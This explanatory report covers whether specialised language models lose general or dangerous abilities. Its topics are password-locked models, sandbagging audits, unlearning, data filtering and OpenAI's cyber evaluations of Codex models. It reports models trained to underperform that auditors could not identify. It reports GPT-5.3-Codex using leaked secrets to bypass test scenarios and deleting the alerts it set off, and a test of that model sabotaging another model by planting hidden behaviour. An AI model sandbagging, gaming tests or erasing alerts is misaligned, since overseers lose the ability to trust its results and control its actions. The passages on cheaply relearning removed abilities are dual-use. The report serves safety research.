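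A low-rank correction can still reduce general ability, because low rank restricts the correction's direction but not its size. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used rank 16 to adapt three small models to health, law and finance, training less than half a percent of their parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Gemma-2 2B lost 6 to 7 points after training on health or finance. Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after training on law or finance, so the effect depended on the model as well as the method.

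### Is a forgotten ability gone?

Two studies from 2023 gave early evidence that a model often keeps an ability it seems to have lost and merely stops using it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, worked mainly with small models and artificial tasks so that they could examine the models' internal mechanisms. They found that fine-tuning rarely removed an existing ability. It usually added a "wrapper", a small change that affected when the model used the ability but left the underlying mechanism mostly intact. When they trained the models again on a task that needed the old ability, it returned after little training.

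In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) recovered abilities in fine-tuned models without any further training. They suggested that a model first infers what kind of task a prompt sets, and that fine-tuning biases this guess towards the tasks in the new data. To avoid the bias, they translated prompts into languages rare in that data. The models then recovered some of the abilities they had seemed to lose in English.

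Zheng, Cai and colleagues call this effect "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained models on artificial data, which let them control exactly what each model knew. They found that performance on an old task could collapse in the first steps of training on a new one, even though the model still had the knowledge it needed. It had lost the link between that knowledge and the task. Keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed greatly reduced the problem.

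These studies make hidden ability a plausible explanation for many low scores, but they don't establish it for every specialised model. Training on trillions of tokens of code can change a network far more than brief fine-tuning on an artificial task, so the drop to 42.8 on MMLU after training only on code could include a good deal of real loss of ability.

### Experiments with password-locked models

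Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows for certain which ones are there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities deliberately.

A password-locked model is a capable model fine-tuned on strong answers to prompts that contain a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that don't. In the programming experiment, the capable model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the weaker one was Pythia-1B, with 1 billion. After fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model wrote good programs when the prompt contained the password and poor ones otherwise.

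The researchers then tried to restore the full ability without using the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the model's performance with the password. They applied the method to programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU questions.

When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because each answer is only a letter, so the model learns less from each example and can memorise it more easily.

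Training a locked model on one branch of mathematics, or only on problems of one difficulty, also restored its performance on the other branches or difficulties. Demonstrations in one subject could even unlock abilities locked with a different password, though the amount of recovery on MMLU varied between subjects. Someone trying to restore a dangerous ability might therefore not need examples of the dangerous task. However, demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set were not very effective.

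Restoration fell short in three situations:

- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but did not reach its full ability, however many demonstrations it saw.
- When the task was explaining errors in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations left a large gap. The researchers think that the locked model could not imitate this style of explanation well, because examples of its own best answers brought it very close to full performance.
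- When there were no demonstrations and the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, success depended on the starting point. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours the good ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming and explaining errors, but it worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution for training to reward.

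The result for weak demonstrations matters for safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If a new model is much better than the source of its demonstrations, such a test can underestimate the new model's capabilities.

These locks may be easy to remove only because the researchers added them at the end of training. To test this, they trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the task normally and then received the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data as unlocking the first, but still not much.

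Later researchers made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Careful prompting could still produce correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered programming ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored these models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement alone did not prove that a model had been.

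### The cost of bringing an ability back

Restoring a hidden ability takes very little computation. Suppose someone has a model with 7 billion parameters and 512 demonstrations of 500 tokens each, and trains on all of them ten times. That comes to 2.56 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.56 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens would take

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

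or nearly 800,000 times as much. At the speed that JetBrains achieved when it trained Mellum, a single H100 chip could do the restoration in about six minutes, while the pretraining would occupy it for more than eight years.

Reinforcement learning also takes little compute on this scale. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64 in each of 50 rounds. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the procedure needs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than three times as much as training on the demonstrations.

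A few hundred multiple-choice questions can't teach a model 57 subjects, so if its scores recover across all of them, most of the knowledge must have been there already. Recovery after training on millions of examples would be much harder to interpret, because a model can learn a lot from that many.

Restoring a lost ability takes more than computation, however. Good demonstrations of a difficult skill have to come from a person or model that already has it, and a malicious user may have access to neither. If restoration depends on reinforcement learning, the user must be able to tell good answers from bad ones, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but much harder for a laboratory procedure that would take weeks to try. These requirements give some protection against a user who lacks expertise, though much less if demonstrations from a harmless subject work nearly as well.

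An attacker would have little need to restore the general abilities of the four specialists in the table, because anyone can download their base models. Restoring lost abilities matters more when the base model is private, or when the attacker needs the domain skill and the missing ability in one model.

### How closely locked models resemble specialised ones

Password-locked models are useful for testing elicitation methods. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, evaluators shouldn't rely on it to show that another model lacks the ability. Success is less informative, because real abilities may be harder to find than artificially locked ones.

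Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for this. A locked model may simply check for the password and then choose between two ways of answering, while a naturally hidden ability could depend on its context in much more complicated ways. Before locking most of the models, the researchers also trained the capable version to do the task especially well, which may have made the strong behaviour easier to recover with a few demonstrations. Finally, the weak answers that the locked models imitated were still attempts at the task, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward, which it would not have with a model that never attempts the task.

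Another difference between specialisation and password-locking is that locking trains the model to keep its hidden ability, since it must still produce strong answers half of the time. Training a model on security reports doesn't reward it for remembering organic chemistry. That knowledge may survive because nothing interferes with it, or gradually disappear as training changes the weights it depends on. The locking experiments can't show which happens, because the researchers designed them so that the ability would survive.

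Experiments on specialised models could test whether a drop in general benchmark scores means that the knowledge is gone. Researchers could take a coding model that has lost several points on MMLU, fine-tune it on a few hundred questions from half of the subjects, and test it on the other half. They would do the same with its general base model and with a coding model trained from scratch. If the specialist quickly caught up with its base in the subjects it had not practised, it had probably kept the knowledge. If it improved no more than the model trained from scratch, which had never learned those subjects, the knowledge was probably gone.

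Cisco's training of its security models was a rough version of the first half of this experiment. After Kassianik and colleagues trained a model on security text, it scored 59.3 on MMLU, 2.4 points below Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues then trained it on about 2 million examples, nearly three-quarters of them from outside security, and it finished 1.5 points below Meta's instruction-following version. The gap may have narrowed because the examples revived old knowledge, because they taught new material, or because the two teams ran the test differently. Whatever the reason, the loss was already small before this second round of training. Most of the specialised models here still answer most of the questions when asked directly, without a password or careful retraining.

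## Can dangerous abilities be removed for good?

Specialisation leaves most of a general model's knowledge in place, so a developer who wants a model to lack a dangerous ability usually has to remove it on purpose. The developer can do this before training, by filtering the data, or after training, through unlearning. In a newer approach, knowledge localisation, the developer trains the model to store the unwanted knowledge in one small part of the network, then deletes that part.

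Someone who can retrain the model can undo any of these methods, so the realistic aim is to make restoring an ability take about as much training as teaching it for the first time. Researchers measure this with relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the altered model on the removed material and record how much training it needs to match the original.

Most of these tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as ordinary medicine or the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and computer security, which border on dangerous ones. Random guessing scores about 25%.

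### Unlearning after training

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, runs training backwards on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. It minimises

L = −L_forget + λL_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction errors on the two sets, and λ sets how much importance the developer gives to keeping everything else. Because of the minus sign, the model improves on this measure by getting worse at the forget set.

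Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the activity in some of its layers towards a random direction, so the later layers receive little usable information. On the retain set, training keeps the activity close to what it was before.

Both methods lower a model's scores on the forget set, but the knowledge could still be in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) checked for this by making models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, unlearn collections of unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained each model on four-fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the other 157. Knowing the date of one event is almost no help in guessing the date of another, so a model that answers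 the remaining questions correctly must have retained those facts after unlearning.

Retraining restored accuracy on those remaining questions to at least 88% of the original model's level for every unlearning method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. Unlearning also seemed more durable for facts the model had only recently learned through fine-tuning, so tests that use such facts may overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

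An attacker may not need related facts to restore a removed ability. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the lost performance. Rephrasing the questions or putting five worked examples before them sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested unlearning on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. After a standard method, the model answered about 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, which is close to guessing. Relearning from 60 samples raised its score to 63%, but only to 36% when the researchers had added their own protection. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports smaller recoveries in both biology and computer security.

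However, sixty samples is a very weak attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained models on much more of the biology material and tried a wide enough range of training settings to find one that worked. None of the well-known unlearning methods in its comparison prevented relearning. The comparison predates the two newer methods, which would need to pass the same kind of test before anyone relied on them.

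### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

The most promising repair for unlearning builds on an experiment that examined why unlearning is so shallow. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When the researchers taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual model still learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and learned from the English-only model's outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model.

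The two imitators behaved alike, but the one built from the old weights still retained knowledge of Korean. This is a serious problem for any method that judges success by a model's answers, because the knowledge was still easy to recover even when the model perfectly imitated one that lacked it.

One proposed way to remove a dangerous ability is to apply ordinary unlearning and then distil the result, which means training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. The new network learns what the unlearned model still does, but not the suppressed knowledge, because that doesn't appear in the outputs it imitates. In some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the new network relearned the missing ability almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

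Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version that only partly destroys the old one before repairing it by distillation. It sets the weights to

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

where θ_old is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1 the network starts afresh. Higher values of α made relearning slower and the repair more costly. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

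The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a general model from Google. Relearning slowed for both biology and computer security questions, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods balanced slower relearning against general performance equally well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to pretrain it. The strongest evidence for the method comes from very small models. The approach is still attractive to companies that already distil their large models into cheaper ones, because they would only have to add the unlearning step.

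### Cutting out the ability to code

A developer can also try to find the parts of a network that support an ability and delete them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did this with programming. They measured how active each neuron was on computer code and on general text, and gave it the score

score = activity on code / (activity on general text + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measured the rest again and repeated the process. Measuring again matters because other neurons sometimes take over the work of deleted ones.

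In OPT-6.7B, an older general model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. A milder cut reduced accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on general text. Programming is thus partly separate from the model's other abilities, but removing nearly all of it would damage them. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was even harder.

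Pochinkov and Schoots expected deletion to remove an ability more thoroughly than fine-tuning does, but they did not test how quickly retraining would bring it back. In the small networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned, a little more training often restored part of the unwanted skill, which gives some reason for doubt.

### Filtering the data before training

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model is never taught the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran one of the largest public tests of this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

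To decide what to leave out, they had a language model list telling terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive areas of biology. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main pretraining corpus. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. The full two-stage process would add less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

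Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the removed material. They did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity.

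The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training. That is still very little computation. For a model of this size, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives

Retraining: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Pretraining: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

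so the retraining took about one part in 1,800 of the original computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat this as enough to undo the safeguard and put the price of one such run at about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier, but hope the difficulty of getting the data will be a stronger one. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous data, which could be harder to assemble.

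Filtering has another weakness that is even easier to exploit. Filtered models lack certain facts, but they can still read and use those facts when someone supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a web search turns up the information, a person could find it without the model. That is a good answer where the danger lies in a single fact, but a more capable model could also help the person interpret and combine what they found.

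### Filtering word by word

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. An article about cheese may contain one sentence about disease, and the developer must either discard the article or keep the sentence. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

An earlier project at Anthropic, where Rathi works, filtered out whole documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They labelled a sample of text, trained a small classifier to recognise medical tokens in context, and ran it over the whole training corpus. They either let the model read the medical tokens without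 learning to predict them or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on medical exam questions after either token blanking or document filtering. It lost a little ability in biology and had no detectable loss in more distant subjects. With medical tokens blanked out, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less. The effect was stronger in larger models.

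The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and relearning is far easier than that figure might imply. A model that had been unable to read the medical tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to match the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU. The ratio was only 3 when the model had been able to read those tokens, and 1.5 for document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering, but the two teams used different subjects, filters and unlearning methods, so there is no single figure for how much more durable filtering is.

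Some researchers worry that a model has to understand dangerous material to refuse requests for it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. It could apparently distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, which is enough for a blanket refusal. Document filtering did worse, because the resulting model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

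A developer can go further and train against the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medicine. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only with filtering to catch up with an unfiltered one. Of the methods covered here, this one slowed relearning the most relative to filtering, though the model was fairly small and the subject harmless.

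### Confining knowledge to removable parts

All filters make mistakes. One of O'Brien and colleagues' classifiers could catch 98% of the hazardous documents only if more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Knowledge localisation is meant to cope with such errors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of it through Anthropic's fellowship programme and tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It works as follows:

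1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for biology. In this experiment it was one of 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on an article that is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
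4. On all other articles, the whole network trains normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The unlabelled articles may contain biology that the classifier missed, but once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise, it tends to absorb that too. The researchers measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The part of the network that remained after the removal had learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

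The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens, of which about 137 million (3.7%) were biology. That allows a direct comparison between relearning biology and learning it the first time.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to match the unaltered model | As a share of the biology in the original training data |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 62% |
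| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million | 67% |
| Localisation | 92 million | 67% |

After RMU, the model needed less than a tenth of the original biology text to relearn the subject, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. After filtering or localisation, it needed about two-thirds. A model that already knows English and general science naturally needs less text, so filtering and localisation come close to making someone teach it the subject again.

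Models trained with localisation relearned the removed knowledge at least as quickly as those trained with the stricter filter, but they kept more of the neighbouring subjects. Localisation slowed training on general knowledge by about 5–6%. One training run produces both a complete model, which the developer could offer to trusted researchers, and a reduced one for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect users could still supply the missing information in a prompt. Maiwald and colleagues cite later work by Roland and colleagues on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

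### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers have already used filtering as a safeguard for models that learn from data other than ordinary text. Evo 2 is a genome language model, trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They then released the weights, so anyone can train the model further.

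This made Evo 2 a natural test of whether the safeguard lasts. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses the 7-billion-parameter version as its main test case for that reason. In another study, cited by Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viral genomes its developers had excluded, and some abilities with potential for misuse improved. It is unclear how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

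Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with protein models instead. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model family, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. It also removed most of the benefit of scale for viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. For other proteins, the figure was 99%.

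Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or just under $80 of computing time. That is no more than about 0.4% of the roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP used to pretrain the same model. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, and the researchers think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones.

The price is low partly because most of the relevant protein data is public, so O'Brien and colleagues' argument that hazardous data is hard to obtain is much less reassuring here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may have to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. They do find one reason for optimism about controlling data, which is that leaving out some families of viruses mainly affected the models' performance on those families. This suggests that the models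 could not easily work out the missing families from the rest. However, their tests measured prediction, and nobody yet has a good way to convert a change in those scores into a change in the risk of harm.

### Why a fact is easier to remove than a skill

Deeb and Roger give a precise definition of removing a fact. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

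I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In their example, the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is truly gone, examining the weights gives no help in choosing between the two years.

This works because nobody can deduce the year from general principles. It doesn't work for questions a model can answer by reasoning, because the model could lose the answer and then derive it again. The researchers made their own version of WMDP partly because the original contains questions that test skill as well as knowledge.

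Facts also tend to come from a small number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering works for specialised biology but does much less to prevent toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Multi-step reasoning is even harder to filter out, because legal arguments, repair manuals and mathematical proofs all involve it. Removing everything that teaches reasoning would leave very little to train on.

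Coding requires facts, such as a language's syntax and the names of its functions, and skills, such as breaking a problem into steps. A filter can easily recognise text that contains those facts, but a model can also learn to break problems into steps by studying mathematics. A general model that had never seen a program would therefore already have that skill if someone later taught it to code.

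A skill is easier to remove when it has a clear boundary. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, then removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The removed skills returned much more slowly after unlearning and distillation than after unlearning alone. But the researchers had generated the problems themselves, so they knew which skill each one belonged to. Ordinary text isn't labelled by skill. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier selects text by subject, so it could miss text that improves an ability without mentioning it.

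Many dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. A programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand it in much the same way as an attacker who exploits it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering training data can limit a model's hacking ability without also limiting its ability to help with cyber defence. Another open question it lists is whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter would correctly classify as harmless.

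How much protection missing facts provide depends on the model's remaining skills. A weak model may be unable to use a scientific paper in its prompt, while a strong one could combine information from several. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models learn from the few examples the filter misses, or from search results. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to show whether this would happen.

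Filtering suits the maker of a specialised model better than the maker of a general one. A coding company can filter biology, medicine and chemistry very strictly, because its customers will hardly notice if the model also loses knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It can't filter out the ability to find flaws in software, which is part of what its customers pay for.

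## Do coding models have narrow risks?

Useful skills are hardest to separate from dangerous ones in coding, because customers and attackers both want a model that can find mistakes in a program.

### Why programming and hacking draw on the same skills

Programmers spend much of their time working out why software does something its author didn't intend. A security vulnerability is a mistake of this kind that an outsider can take advantage of, for instance to read someone else's files. An exploit is the program or input they use to do it.

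Someone fixing an ordinary bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses which of the programmer's assumptions has failed, and runs the program to check. Hunting for vulnerabilities is much the same, except that the hunter looks for assumptions someone could break on purpose. Defenders also have reasons to write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and if it stops working after a repair, the repair has probably succeeded. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives other examples of techniques that security staff need for checking repairs and responding to break-ins, and that attackers can use for theft or disruption. Because defenders and attackers do such similar work, a model's developer often can't tell from a request which of them is asking.

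Programming and hacking also both reward persistence. Coding models now usually work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for Codex, its coding agent. It was the first model the company had trained to keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This helps with large programming projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the ability to keep working on long tasks was also one of the main reasons for the model's higher cybersecurity scores, because hacking involves trying many paths and reading long logs.

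General models have improved at hacking too. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes it as a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. On *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120.

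The two models were much closer on a set of hacking puzzles from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. At expert difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. AISI took the results as a sign that hacking ability is emerging as a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't see what either company trained on, so they can't rule out that security material helped. But if AISI is right, a developer can't keep a strong coding model from learning to hack just by leaving hacking out of its training.

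### How a coding model came to be treated as High risk

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High, the level below Critical, if it removes the bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

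OpenAI examined past incidents that had caused severe harm in either of these ways. Each had required the attackers to discover advanced exploits, carry an attack through from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. The company has a test for each skill:

- Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles in which the model has to break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI uses professional-level puzzles and counts one as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.
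- Cyber Range places the model in an imitation network, where it has to plan and carry out an operation with many steps. The model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.
- CVE-Bench measures consistency. The model has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications without seeing their source code, and its score is the success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, three times each for the later models.

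The scoring rules make a large difference. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would have an 81% chance of passing a Cyber Range scenario, but would score only 10% under the CVE-Bench rule. Cyber Range therefore measures what a model can do at its best, while CVE-Bench is a better measure of how far an attacker could rely on it.

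GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on both the puzzles and CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex, released a month later, was stronger on both, but OpenAI judged that it still made mistakes too often for attacks at scale. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

The table gives the Cyber Range results, with the general model GPT-5.2 Thinking for comparison.

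| Model | Kind | Older scenarios passed (of 11) | New scenarios passed (of 4) | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Coding | 9 | 0 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | General | 7 | Not tested | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 8 | 0 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 10 | 2 | Treated as High |

OpenAI's published totals are 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the 47% counts four scenarios that GPT-5.2 Thinking wasn't tested on as failures. On the 11 scenarios that both models attempted, they scored 64% and 91%.

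OpenAI applied the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out High capability as it could for earlier models. It did not conclude that the model had that capability. A model must pass all three tests to be rated High, but OpenAI does not regard passing them as sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The puzzles have solutions planned in advance, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the imitation networks lack active defenders and the clutter of a network that people use.

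This reasoning is cautious only if the elicitation is thorough, so OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten context windows during testing.

The new rating may also make the change between models seem larger than it was. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles. Its CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%, but that is only about three more successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. A real gain of that size would still matter in a long operation. If each step's success rate rose from 87% to 90%, the chance of completing ten steps in a row would rise from 25% to 35%. The clearest improvement was on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight.

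GPT-5.3-Codex also found two routes through Cyber Range that OpenAI hadn't planned. In both cases, the model used secrets exposed in the test system's logs to get round the intended problem, and in one case it deleted the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI closed these routes, the model solved one scenario in the intended way and failed the other. Finding an unplanned weakness is closer to what a real attacker does than solving a prepared puzzle, so these successes are stronger evidence of hacking ability than an ordinary pass.

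A coding model's skill can be dangerous in other ways too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another AI model by fine-tuning it, for example to plant hidden behaviour. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. The tasks were short, ran in an isolated environment, and didn't test whether the model could hide what it had done. OpenAI also checks whether its models could speed up AI research. A High rating would mean that a model performs like a capable mid-career research engineer, and OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex.

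### What the coding models know about biology

OpenAI also treats all three Codex models as High in biology and chemistry, as it does its other recent models. Its tests focus on laboratory troubleshooting, because a person trying to make a biological weapon would often lack practical know-how.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.3-Codex's result |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is obscure to anyone outside the field | Similar to GPT-5.2-Codex |
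| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions on problems in virology experiments | Above the median expert (22.1%) |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on published procedures with errors added | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on procedures that are not available online | Similar to GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex |

Experts scored low in virology partly because a question can have more than one correct answer, which makes it harder. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, close to the 80% that experts reached by consensus, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 73%. GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score of any model in OpenAI's virology comparison, ahead of the general model OpenAI made it from.

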